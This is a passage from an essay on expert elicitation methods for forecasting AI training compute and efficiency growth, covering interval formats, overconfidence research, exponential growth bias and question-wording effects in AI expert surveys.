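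The label also determines how wide a curve the modeller fits. Suppose Ana answers "2.8x to 5.8x" whatever confidence level she is asked for. If the elicitor asked for her quartiles, the fitted lognormal has a 90% interval of about 1.7x to 9.8x. If he asked for a 90% interval, the fitted distribution is less than half as wide on a log scale. This is another reason to prefer quartiles to extreme percentiles, even though quartiles require more extrapolation into the tails.

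### Judging an interval instead of producing one

If people doubt their own 90% intervals, the elicitor can ask them how likely those intervals are to contain the answer. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments that compared producing an interval with judging one. People who produced intervals were overconfident, as usual. The overconfidence almost disappeared when people instead judged the probability that the same intervals contained the answer.

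Winman and colleagues turned this into a procedure in which the expert never has to think of an interval's limits herself. The elicitor shows an interval and asks how likely it is to contain the true value. If he wants an 80% interval and the answer is lower than 80%, he widens the interval and asks again. For example, Ana might say 50% for 3x to 5.3x, then 70% for 2.5x to 6.4x, and finally 80% for 2x to 8x.

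Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested a shorter, four-step version with experts. It asks for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, without naming a confidence level, then asks how confident the expert is that the interval contains the truth. Once rescaled to 80% confidence, the experts' intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*. That is an average overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 20.3). Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on previous studies. But those studies used different questions and participants, so the format may not explain all of the improvement.

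Members of the public have done nearly as well with a similar method. In three online experiments, adults in Canada and the United States answered questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head, or what percentage of other participants had petted a cat in the past three days. Their intervals, rescaled to 80%, had hit rates of 65%, 67% and 62%. The researchers recruited 1,312 people but analysed only 550, because many failed attention checks or gave incomplete or contradictory answers, such as a best guess outside their own range.

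| Format | Stated confidence | Hit rate | Width as a share of what calibration needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single range, typical result (McKenzie and colleagues) | 90% | about 50% | 41% |
| Single range (Soll and Klayman) | 80% | 39% | 40% |
| Two separate limits (Soll and Klayman) | 80% | 57% | 62% |
| Limits, best guess, own confidence: experts (Speirs-Bridge and colleagues) | 80% after rescaling | 68% | 78% |
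| Limits, best guess, own confidence: online adults | 80% after rescaling | 62%–67% | 69%–76% |

The last column again assumes a bell curve centred on the best guess. Only the two Soll and Klayman rows compare formats within one study, so the table can't be used to rank all the formats.

The rescaling also affects the last two rows. The online experiments used a proportional rule, which multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80 and divides it by the stated confidence. If an expert says "3x to 6x, best guess 4x, 60% confident", the rule stretches each side by a third and gives 2.7x to 6.7x. But under a bell curve, an 80% interval is 1.52 times as wide as a 60% one, and applying that factor on a log scale gives 2.6x to 7.4x. The proportional rule therefore makes the interval too narrow when the stated confidence is below 80% and too wide when it is above 80%. Elicitors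 who use the four-step method for growth rates should rescale in logarithms, or fit a lognormal to the limits and the stated confidence.

### Fixed values

Fixed-value questions also ask people to judge a given value rather than produce their own. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards found better calibration for this format in 1978. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared the two formats using a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector whose size represents a probability. People found the value that matched a fixed sector in the fixed-probability version, and the probability that matched a fixed value in the fixed-value version.

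Abbas and colleagues describe a slight but consistent advantage for fixed values. The estimated quantiles were more accurate and more precise, and people contradicted themselves less often. An example of a contradiction is giving a lower probability of staying below 8x than below 5x. The method was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

The benefit was also modest in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Ferretti, Guney and colleagues, 2016). The participants were 110 undergraduates at the Polytechnic University of Turin who had taken a statistics course. They answered ten questions, half on the environment and half on general knowledge, and the most accurate student won 100 euros. Everyone first gave a lowest and a highest value that they were absolutely sure of. The fixed-probability groups then gave a median,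 a value that the answer had a 10% chance of falling below, and a value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. For the fixed-value groups, the experimenters marked points 10%, 50% and 90% of the way along each student's own range and asked for the probability that the answer was below each point.

After that, the students had to question their ranges. Some tried to explain how the truth could lie outside them. Others considered a hypothetical bet that paid 1 euro if the truth was on the expected side of a limit and cost 100 euros if it wasn't. This bet is worth taking only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 101, so anyone who refused it had to move the limit. In a last bet, which tested the median, students chose the side of it they would rather back. This bet corrected medians quite effectively, but the methods for widening the range helped only slightly.

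Using the expert's own range avoids the anchoring that O'Hagan observed when he chose the values himself. For growth factors, however, the points should be evenly spaced in ratios. If Ana's range is 1x to 16x, the Turin method would ask her about 2.5x, 8.5x and 14.5x. She would put the probability of growth below those values at 19%, 92% and 99%. The experimenters estimated the median by drawing a straight line between the first two points, which here gives 5.0x instead of her actual median of 4x. Spacing the points by ratio would put them at 1.3x, 4x and 12.1x, and the estimated median would be 4x.

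Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2023) later compared three ways of widening distributions under both kinds of question, in *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision in the elicitation*. Bets and explanations were again not very effective. Stretching the range automatically and asking for the whole distribution again worked better, and worked best with fixed values. If Ana first gave a range of 2x to 8x, the analyst might double its width on a log scale, to 1x to 16x, and ask for new probabilities. She could still give the added parts almost no probability. But the analyst chooses the multiplier, so some of the extra width may reflect his judgement instead of hers.

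With explanations and bets, the expert has to find fault with an answer she has already given, while with stretching she answers a new question. This fits the broader pattern that people judge ranges better than they produce them.

### Bins covering the whole range

Bins let an expert answer several fixed-value questions at once. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) divided the full range of possible answers into intervals and asked people for the probability of each. The probabilities had to add up to 100%, so people could not ignore any part of the range. This method, called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), reduced overprecision in three experiments. In one of them, described in Haran's dissertation, every participant used three formats, and SPIES had a significantly higher hit rate than either 90% intervals or separately asked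 5th and 95th percentiles.

That result is encouraging for roulette, which is much the same format with chips. But people tend to spread chips too evenly, which widens their distributions whether or not it improves them. If Ana had no idea where to put her chips and spread them evenly over bins of equal ratio from 1x to 16x, her 80% interval would be 1.3x to 12.1x, which would contain most plausible growth rates for compute. Her penalty on the quantile score, measured in orders of magnitude, would be 0.10, compared with 0.06 for an interval of 2x to 8x, as long as growth fell inside both. Comparing only hit rates would miss this difference. Haran and colleagues found that the advantage of SPIES held up when they changed the total range and the number of bins, so it is less likely to have come from one lucky choice of bins.

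Some later evidence favours point predictions over bins. In a laboratory comparison, people who made several point predictions at once, under a payment rule that encouraged honest answers, were less overconfident than people who assigned probabilities to bins. They also answered faster, and their answers better predicted their later behaviour. But among participants who knew little about the question, point predictions produced less accurate distributions.

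Hu and Simmons (2019), in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, found that writing down a full distribution usually made people more overconfident in their predictions. They had expected it to make people less sure. Participants predicted sports games or other participants' preferences, then reported their confidence through rating scales, probabilities or bets with real stakes. Hu and Simmons think that writing down a distribution reinforces what people already believe.

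This doesn't directly contradict Haran and colleagues, who measured how often intervals contained the true value, while Hu and Simmons measured confidence in a prediction. An expert could fill in sensible bins for compute growth and still be too confident that growth will stay above 4x. If a model needs both a distribution and the probability of a particular event, the elicitor could calculate that probability from the bins instead of asking for it afterwards.

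### Spreads

Early experiments on spreads tested how well people judge the variability of numbers. Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan's 2005 review and Dstl's guide both report that people do this badly. In Goldstein and Taleb's experiment, people tended to confuse the standard deviation with the average move. None of this work measures how often the true value falls within the range an expert gives, such as "4x, within a factor of 2".

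Suppose Ben is perfectly calibrated but, because of that confusion, reports the average size of his errors as a standard deviation. His distribution is then a fifth too narrow, so the modeller's 80% interval extends only 1.02 true standard deviations to each side and would contain the truth 69% of the time. Misunderstanding this one term could therefore lower coverage by 11 percentage points, about as much as the experts' remaining overconfidence in the four-step method. Real experts may both misunderstand the term and be overconfident.

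Using a single margin for both sides of the best guess may also lose the advantage of asking for separate limits. Soll and Klayman's participants did better when they thought about a low value and a high value in turn. Someone who gives a factor of 2 thinks about one number and gets both limits from it. Soll and Klayman's result suggests that a single margin would make spreads narrower, but nobody seems to have tested this.

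Attaching a confidence level to the margin, as in "within a factor of 2, with 80% confidence", makes the arithmetic unambiguous but probably doesn't make the margin well calibrated. If experts give intervals of nearly the same width whatever the confidence level, Ben might give the same factor of 2 for 50% or 90%. It is safer to ask him for a realistic margin first, and then for the chance that growth will fall inside it. This is close to the four-step method and takes only one more question than asking for a spread alone.

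### Why people's intervals are too narrow

Knowing what causes overprecision would help an elicitor choose a format for a subject on which the formats haven't been tested. Psychologists have proposed several causes, and three of them lead to fairly clear predictions.

The oldest explanation for narrow intervals is anchoring. People start from their best guess, move outwards to find the limits and stop too soon. If so, it should help to ask for the best guess last or to start with values far from it. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), by Block and Harper, tested this and found instead that people who first wrote down a best guess gave better calibrated intervals. Soll and Klayman found that the order made no difference to hit rates, as did the three online experiments, which randomly assigned people to give their best guess first or last. The order didn't affect the width of the intervals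 or people's confidence in them either. Giving the limits first did make best guesses slightly more accurate, by about 0.3 standard deviations, which may be reason enough to keep that order even though it doesn't fix narrow intervals.

A second explanation is that people can hold only a few relevant cases in memory at once, and a few cases vary less than all of them. Imagine an expert who remembers four industrial booms and takes their slowest and fastest growth rates as the limits for the next one. If the fifth boom is of the same kind, it has a one in five chance of being the fastest and a one in five chance of being the slowest. Her interval therefore has a hit rate of 60%, however certain it feels. With n remembered cases, the general formula is

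hit rate = (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

She would need nine cases to reach 80%.

Judging an interval avoids much of the problem. If the elicitor names a range that truly contains 80% of booms, then on average 80% of the cases the expert remembers will fall inside it, even if she remembers only four. Any single answer will be rough, but not systematically wrong. This explanation therefore predicts that fixed values and given intervals will do best, which agrees with Winman and colleagues. It also predicts an advantage for asking about the limits separately, since the expert searches her memory again for each one. The benefit should be smaller if she judges an interval she has just produced, because the same cases are still on her mind. Elicitors could test this easily by having Ana and Ben judge each other's intervals.

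The third explanation is that people prefer giving an informative answer to giving a safe one. In ordinary conversation, "between 3x and 5x" is more useful than "between 1x and 50x", even if only the second is almost certain to be right. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* uses this idea to argue that narrow intervals may be reasonable answers to a badly posed question rather than evidence of irrational beliefs. One reader replied that the account of why the behaviour might be rational was not particularly compelling. This dispute matters less to a modeller, because an interval that Ana has narrowed to be helpful is too narrow for a simulation whether or not she was rational to narrow it.

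A preference for informative answers would explain why the width of people's intervals hardly depends on the stated confidence. This is difficult to explain with memory alone, because someone who worked from remembered cases should leave out more of them for a 50% interval than for a 90% one. If people have this preference, they should also be more honest when asked for a probability than for a range, because they can give a probability of 50% without making their answer less useful. The four-step method uses this by letting people give an informative answer first and admit their doubts afterwards.

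The memory and informativeness explanations therefore support similar formats, for different reasons. This makes them hard to distinguish by comparing hit rates, and both could be true. Ferretti and colleagues concluded in 2016 that all the proposed explanations had only weak empirical support. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the psychologist Jon Baron says he doesn't know the literature well, but that it generally suggests overconfidence is a psychological problem. He doesn't expect any mathematical correction to work consistently, but says changing how people think about the question might help a lot.

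### From general knowledge to growth rates

Most of these experiments used questions whose answers somebody already knew, but *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* cites several studies that also found overprecision in forecasts of real quantities, including studies by Soll and Klayman and by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues. Working in the field doesn't eliminate it either. McKenzie and colleagues asked IT professionals and students about the IT industry and about the students' university, and the two groups were about equally overconfident.

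Forecasting a series of numbers is closer to forecasting growth. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), people's interval forecasts were overconfident at first but improved significantly after feedback. People improved mostly by learning to judge how noisy the series was, not merely by giving extremely wide intervals.

Weather forecasters, who are remarkably well calibrated, find out almost every day whether they were right. Forecasters of AI growth get much less feedback. Someone who forecasts average compute growth over five years has to wait five years for one result, which may itself be only an outsider's estimate. The feedback on efficiency forecasts is worse, because researchers still disagree about the past growth rate. Elicitors can't count on experience to correct intervals that are too narrow, so the format of the question matters more.

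The kind of uncertainty is different too. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues describe how people may see an uncertain event either as one draw from a class of similar events, like a coin flip, or as a unique fact that somebody could know. The height of the Eiffel Tower is clearly the second kind. Growth in training compute over the next two years is a mixture, because existing contracts and construction already determine part of it, while the rest depends on events that haven't happened. A format that helps people recall facts may therefore help less when they have to imagine a financial crisis or a new training method.

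Another reason for caution is that the online experiments used answers between 0% and 100%, so no one could be off by more than 100 percentage points. Growth factors have no upper limit, and published estimates for efficiency run from 2.5x to 60x a year. An expert who understands "efficiency" differently from the elicitor will also give an interval in the wrong place, whatever the question format.

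As in these experiments, experts who give an 80% interval for a growth rate in one step will probably make it too narrow, and asking for the limits separately or for a judgement of probability is likely to help. The sizes of the error and the improvement are much less certain. The 39% and 57% hit rates from Soll and Klayman are not a sound basis for predicting hit rates for compute or for widening every interval by the same amount. Correcting intervals after the elicitation requires evidence about the particular experts and questions.

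No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to different question formats when asking about growth in training compute or algorithmic efficiency. Surveys of AI researchers have varied the format of questions about when AI will reach certain abilities, but dates are a different kind of quantity from growth.

A direct test would need about 300 independent answers in each format to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a hit rate of 57% from one of 68% at the usual 5% significance level. Recruiting 600 people to forecast compute growth in 2027 wouldn't provide independent answers, because every interval would be judged against the same outcome. If growth turned out to be 12x, nearly everyone would miss, and if it were 5x, even narrow intervals would contain it.

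Questions about the past would be quicker. Researchers could ask AI specialists to estimate the training compute of many individual models whose figures they don't know, assign the question formats at random and compare the answers with Epoch AI's estimates. They would have to choose models with fairly reliable estimates, because errors in those estimates would be counted as misses by the specialists. This would test the formats with AI specialists and on training compute itself, which has a huge range and a skewed distribution, but it wouldn't test how well the specialists imagine the future.

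## Asking for a rate, a doubling time or a future level

Ana could say that training compute will grow 4x a year, that it will double every six months, or that the largest training run in five years will use about 1,000 times as much compute as today's. All three describe the same growth, but the choice still matters because averages and standard deviations don't convert directly from one unit to another, and because people who answer in different units give systematically different forecasts.

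### Converting quantiles and averages

Ana's percentiles convert as follows:

| Percentile of growth | Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Compute in five years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2x | 0.30 | 12 months | 32 |
| 50th | 4x | 0.60 | 6 months | 1,024 |
| 90th | 8x | 0.90 | 4 months | 32,768 |

Faster growth always means a shorter doubling time. If there is a 10% chance that compute grows by more than 8x a year, there is also a 10% chance that it doubles in less than four months. The 90th percentile of growth therefore corresponds to the 10th percentile of doubling time, and the median growth rate converts to the median doubling time. This holds for any distribution, so the modeller can convert quantiles without fitting a curve. Shrinking compute has no doubling time, so the modeller should record it as "never doubles" and rank it with the longest doubling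 times.

Means don't convert in this way. Suppose growth of 2x, 4x and 8x a year are equally likely. The mean growth factor is 4.7x, the mean in orders of magnitude is 0.60 a year, or 4x, and the mean doubling time is 7.3 months, or 3.1x a year. Over five years, these averages compound to about 2,200-fold, 1,000-fold and 290-fold. An average forecast is therefore ambiguous unless the modeller says which unit he averaged in.

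Spreads have the same problem. On the 80% reading, Ben's "4x, within a factor of 2" means growth of 2x to 8x a year, or doubling times of 4 to 12 months. That range extends two months below his best guess of six months and six months above it. If he had answered "six months, plus or minus two" instead, his range would be 4 to 8 months, or 2.8x to 8x a year.

Ana's lognormal has no mean doubling time. It gives a little probability to growth so close to zero that doubling would take centuries, and a few such draws keep shifting the average no matter how many draws the modeller simulates. He can still report the median, which is six months.

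### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by the same factor each period. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue a series that grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year. The correct value for the tenth year was e^10, about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants gave less than half of that.

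Wagenaar and Sagaria described such answers with a formula, which Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, write in this form:

believed level = α × starting level × (1 + growth rate)^(β × time)

Someone with no bias has α = 1 and β = 1. In the 1975 experiments, α was 1 or slightly more, but β was typically below 0.2, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. People continued the series at a constant rate that was much too low. Someone with a β of 0.2 would treat growth of 4x a year as 4^0.2, or 1.3x, and would expect compute to grow 4x in five years instead of 1,024x.

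The unit makes a large difference to the size of the error. For *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) recruited 459 students at Swiss universities in March 2020, none of them studying science or mathematics. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease and answered without calculators. Some read that cases were growing by 26% a day, and others that cases were doubling every three days, which is almost the same speed. Half of each group estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and the other half estimated how long it would take to reach a million.

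| Description of growth | Median estimate of cases after 30 days (correct: about 1 million) | Share underestimating growth | Median estimate of time to 1 million cases (correct: 30 days) | Share underestimating growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 90% | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 67% | 30 days | 21% |

Cases in this example grow about 1,000-fold, as compute does in five years at 4x a year. A modeller who worked backwards from the students' estimates to an annual growth rate over five years would get 1.7x from an estimate of 15,000 cases (a 15-fold increase) and 3.0x from an estimate of 256,000 (a 263-fold increase). He would conclude that the students expected slow growth, although they all knew the true rate.

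The error was smaller when growth was slower. At 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days, the correct answer was about 13,000 cases, and the medians were 5,000 and 15,000. Questions about a future level should therefore be safer over two years than over ten. Warning people about the bias probably won't remove it, because 83% of the students given a growth rate and 91% of those given a doubling time thought most others had guessed too low.

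The students knew the growth rate and only had to compound it, while AI forecasters have to estimate the rate itself. Forecasters can also use a calculator, which should reduce errors but may not eliminate them. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish arithmetic problems, which a calculator could solve, from conceptual ones, which it couldn't. They also found that people strongly overestimated how accurate their answers were.

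Asking for a date seems to work best for people who think in doubling times. The elicitor could ask when the largest training run will use 200 times as much compute as today's, instead of asking how much compute it will use in five years. If growth is steady, Ana's rates of 8x, 4x and 2x a year reach that level in 2.5, 3.8 and 7.6 years, so the 90th percentile of growth again becomes the 10th percentile of time.

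For algorithmic efficiency, an interviewer could ask about a quantity that falls over time, such as the fraction of the compute used to train today's best model that will be enough to match it in three years. If efficiency improves 4x a year, the answer is 1/64. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people misjudged decreasing series considerably less than increasing ones, although only about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave the statistically correct answer.

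### Prices and returns

Stock market experiments are closer to real forecasting because participants aren't told the growth rate. In *Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts* (a 2005 working paper that became a journal article in 2007), Glaser, Langer and colleagues gave about 250 students at two German universities seven stock market series. Half forecast future prices and the other half forecast returns, which are percentage changes in price. Each student gave a median and a confidence interval.

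Students asked to forecast returns expected higher returns from rising series, and lower returns from falling series, than students asked to forecast prices. Asking for a rate therefore made people extend the trend further in both directions. Both groups underestimated volatility, but those asked for returns gave narrower intervals and so underestimated it more. The differences were smaller among students with more financial education.

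Compute has been rising steeply, so asking for a rate would probably produce a higher median and a narrower interval than asking for a future level. The narrow interval can be addressed, for example, by asking for the two limits separately. A low forecast of the level is harder to correct, because the interviewer can't tell from the number alone whether the expert failed to compound the growth or expects a slowdown. This favours asking for a rate, although the evidence comes from students and share prices.

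The question and the chart shown with it can shift forecasts in opposite directions. In *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets*, Glaser, Iliewa and Weber found that asking for returns instead of prices raised expectations by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points a month, while showing bar charts of returns instead of line charts of prices lowered them by 1.0 to 1.7 points. An extra 2.4 points a month compounds to about 33% over a year. Experience was not a useful remedy, though people who scored higher on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer, were less affected. Knowing the field may therefore not protect AI specialists from these effects.

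One advantage of asking for total growth is that the answers may better reflect the beliefs people act on. In *Measuring Long-Run Expectations that Correlate with Investment Decisions*, Haan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked more than 3,000 people in the United States to forecast either the stock market's average annual growth over ten years or its total growth over the same period. Participants also made a fictional ten-year investment decision. Forecasts of total growth were more pessimistic, which is consistent with exponential growth bias, but they predicted the investment decisions about twice as strongly, according to the Berlin School of Economics' *The Secret to Predicting Investment Decisions Is in the Question Itself*. People may quote an annual rate they have heard while acting on a vaguer idea of where the market will end up. If AI experts do the same, their answers about levels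 contain information that their answers about rates lack.

### Inferring growth from two levels

A modeller who infers growth from an expert's forecasts of levels can make the expert look far too confident, even if the expert compounds growth perfectly. This matters in practice because Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute inferred growth ranges from forecasts of levels in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

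Suppose an expert forecasts the compute of the largest training run in two years and in eight years. Call the logarithms of those levels L1 and L2, in orders of magnitude, and let T be the six years between them. Then

growth per year = (L2 − L1) ÷ T

If the two log levels have standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation r, the rule for the variance of a difference gives

standard deviation of growth = √(s1² + s2² − 2 × r × s1 × s2) ÷ T

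The tempting shortcut is to subtract matching quantiles: the 10th percentile of the first level from the 10th percentile of the second, and the 90th from the 90th. If both log levels are normal with means m1 and m2, their 90th percentiles are m1 + 1.28 × s1 and m2 + 1.28 × s2. The difference is (m2 − m1) + 1.28 × (s2 − s1), so the implied standard deviation of growth is

|s2 − s1| ÷ T

The square of s2 − s1 is s1² + s2² − 2 × s1 × s2, which is what the correct formula gives when r = 1. For any lower correlation, the shortcut understates the uncertainty in growth. Using it means assuming that if compute is at its 90th percentile in two years, it will also be exactly at its 90th percentile in eight years.

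With s1 = 0.5, s2 = 0.8, T = 6 and r = 0.5, the correct standard deviation is √0.49 ÷ 6, or 0.12 OOM a year. The shortcut gives 0.3 ÷ 6, or 0.05. The table shows how the answer depends on the correlation, assuming median growth of 4x a year. The shortcut's "80% interval" is 3.5x to 4.6x in every row, and the last column gives its hit rate.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of growth (OOM a year) | Correct 80% interval | Hit rate of the shortcut |
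|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.5x–4.6x | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 3.3x–4.9x | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 2.8x–5.6x | 42% |
| 0 | 0.16 | 2.5x–6.4x | 32% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a perfectly calibrated expert would appear to have a hit rate of 42%, almost as low as the 39% that Soll and Klayman measured for single ranges. The modeller would have caused the whole error. The shortcut is even worse when the expert is equally uncertain about both dates. If s1 and s2 are both 0.5, the shortcut implies that she knows the growth rate exactly.

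A correlation of 1 makes sense only in special cases, such as a known starting level followed by a constant but unknown growth rate. Uncertainty would then be proportional to the time elapsed, so s2 would be four times s1 in this example, not 1.6 times. If growth after the first date doesn't depend on the level reached by then, the correlation is s1 ÷ s2, or 0.63, and the standard deviation of growth is 0.10 OOM, still twice what the shortcut gives.

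An elicitor who already has forecasts of both levels can find the correlation with one more question. He asks the expert to imagine that compute in two years turns out to be at her 90th percentile, and to give a new median for compute in eight years. For normal log levels, the median should rise by

r × 1.28 × s2

With s2 = 0.8, a correlation of 0.5 would raise her median 3.3-fold, and a correlation of 1 would raise it 10.6-fold. If her median doesn't change, the correlation is zero. He could also avoid the problem by asking her directly for percentiles of average growth between the two dates.

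### Wrong starting levels and hidden slowdowns

If the expert is wrong about today's level, the error can pass into the inferred growth rate. Suppose the largest training run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, but Ana thinks it used 10^26. She expects growth of 4x a year and forecasts about 10^29 FLOP in five years. If the modeller divides her forecast by the correct starting level, he gets 200-fold growth, or 2.9x a year. The error in orders of magnitude a year is

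log10(actual level ÷ believed level) ÷ years

Short forecasts are therefore the most vulnerable to mistakes about the current level, even though they reduce exponential growth bias. The same mistake would reduce her apparent growth rate to 1.8x in a two-year forecast, but only to 3.4x in a ten-year forecast. The elicitor can prevent these mistakes by stating the current level in the question, or by asking for compute as a multiple of today's largest run.

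No one can state the current level of algorithmic efficiency with much confidence. An expert asked for the total gain since 2024 has to estimate two years of disputed past progress before she can forecast anything. Asking for the gain from today onwards removes this part of the uncertainty.

A single growth rate can also hide an expected slowdown. Suppose Ana thinks that compute will grow 8x, 8x, 4x, 2x and 2x over the next five years. The total is 1,024-fold, the same as for steady growth of 4x a year, but the paths differ:

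| Years from now | Steady growth | Slowing growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 256 |
| 4 | 256 | 512 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 4,096 |

If some capability requires 100 times today's compute, the slowing path reaches it after 2.3 years and the steady path after 3.3. If it requires 10,000 times, the steady path gets there first. A model of AI timelines therefore needs the path of growth as well as the average. Whitfill and colleagues forecast an uneven path of this kind for OpenAI.

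"Average growth" needs a definition too. The ordinary average of Ana's five growth factors is 4.8x, which would compound to about 2,500-fold. The elicitor should instead ask for the constant yearly rate that would produce the same total growth as the five factors. Better still, he can ask for one rate for the next two years and another for the three after that. He then has to ask how the two rates are related, because high growth in the first period may make high growth in the second more or less likely.

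The interviewer shouldn't ask the expert how much a slowdown would reduce future compute. The Swiss students also estimated how many cases a country would avoid by cutting growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer was about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600. Of those who saw this question first, 66% gave a number smaller than the difference between their own later forecasts for fast and slow growth. The figure was 76% among students working with doubling times. It is safer to ask the expert to forecast compute with and without the slowdown, then calculate the difference for them.

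### Showing the trend

An elicitor can prevent some of these mistakes by showing experts the current level and the past trend. A logarithmic axis should make the trend easy to extrapolate, because steady exponential growth appears on it as a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extrapolated trends in scatterplots, and their extrapolations of linear trends were precise and largely unbiased. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, participants underestimated an epidemic most when the axis was linear, and came near the correct values in at least some conditions when it was logarithmic. But *The exponential growth bias in graphs* found that either kind of axis can strongly distort people's interpretation in the wrong context. Labelling a logarithmic chart with actual levels, such as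 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, would make it harder to misread.

The trend could become an anchor, as the high number did for O'Hagan's course participants. "5x a year since 2020" is much more persuasive than a number in a question because it is real evidence. If Ana moves from 4x to 4.8x after seeing it, we can't tell from her new answer whether she learned something or was just drawn towards the number.

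For training compute, the benefit of showing experts the past growth rate probably outweighs the risk when they forecast the next year or two. The rate is fairly well established and most specialists already know it, so hiding it would mainly add errors from people who remember it wrongly. Over five years or more, an expert who stays too close to 5x will underestimate the chance of a slowdown. Showing her the limits on money, power and chips as well as the trend would give her a reason to move away from that rate.

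For algorithmic efficiency, the trend that experts are shown could largely determine their forecasts. An expert who sees only the 2024 estimate of 3x a year may well give a lower forecast than one who sees only MIRI's median of 16x. The elicitor could show several estimates with their definitions, but experts might then anchor on the middle of the list. To measure this effect, the elicitor could randomly assign each expert to see one of these two estimates, while giving everyone the same definition of efficiency. If the two groups' forecasts differed as much as the estimates they saw, the forecasts would mostly reflect the elicitor's choice of estimate.

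As a compromise, the elicitor can state the definition and the current level, take the expert's first percentiles, then show her the trend chart and let her revise them. He keeps both sets of answers so that he can see how far the chart moved her and ask why, though some experts may stick to their first answers to appear consistent.

### Asking for both

Asking for the rate directly avoids the correlation problem and most of the compounding, but growth rates are hard to compare with anything physical. "8x a year" doesn't sound absurd to someone used to 5x, yet over five years it means about 33,000 times today's compute. Epoch AI's figures of 5x annual growth in compute and 3.5x in cost imply that a dollar buys about 1.4x as much training compute each year. If that trend held while compute grew 8x a year, a run that costs $100 million today would be followed in five years by one costing about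 $550 billion. Ana may still think this has a 10% chance of happening, but she should see the implied cost before she answers.

If time allows, the elicitor should therefore ask for the rate in each period, calculate the levels that follow from it, and show the expert both. Ideally, he would ask her to forecast the level before showing her the calculation, so that he can compare the two. For example, she might give a median of 4x a year but expect only 100 times today's compute after five years, which implies about 2.5x a year. She may have failed to compound, or she may have given the current rate while expecting growth to slow.

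He can distinguish these by asking about the level in two years. If she says 16 times today's compute, she has compounded correctly and expects a slowdown later, so her rate for the later years needs changing. If she says 6 times, she is probably underestimating compound growth throughout, and showing her the arithmetic may be enough. Haan and colleagues' results suggest that the level may be closer to what she would act on, so he shouldn't automatically discard it in favor of the rate. The final distribution should come from the numbers she endorses after seeing both.

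## Wording effects in surveys of AI experts

Surveys about when machines will match human abilities are the nearest thing to a test of how question format affects AI forecasts. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In at least the first three surveys, it randomly gave respondents different forms of the same question. The answers are dates rather than growth rates, but they come from AI specialists forecasting AI, unlike the answers in most laboratory experiments.

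### Years for a probability, or a probability for a year

The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this (the fixed-probability question). The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-value question).

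People gave later forecasts when asked for the probability of an event by fixed years than when asked for the year it would reach fixed probabilities. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 and ran a regression on the logarithm of the time until each person's 50% date. The coefficient for the fixed-probability form was −0.34, which means that form shortened the time by 29% (exp(−0.34) = 0.71), with a 95% interval from 1% to 49%. They saw effects of question form in all their forecasting questions and in their pilot studies.

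Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found a larger effect in a separate survey of 296 researchers, most of whom answered in 2019. Their coefficient was −0.57, which makes the time 43% shorter. (The paper says 57%, apparently because it reads the log coefficient directly as a percentage.) They warn that none of the significant results in their regressions would remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. But the effect has had the same direction in every survey that reports it, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

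*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that asking about fixed years also produced later dates in the 2022 survey, but doesn't give the size of the difference. In the paper's own 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the 50% date was 17 years away for people who were given probabilities and 34 years away for people who were given years. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives that survey's combined 50% date, 2042, but not separate dates for the two question forms.

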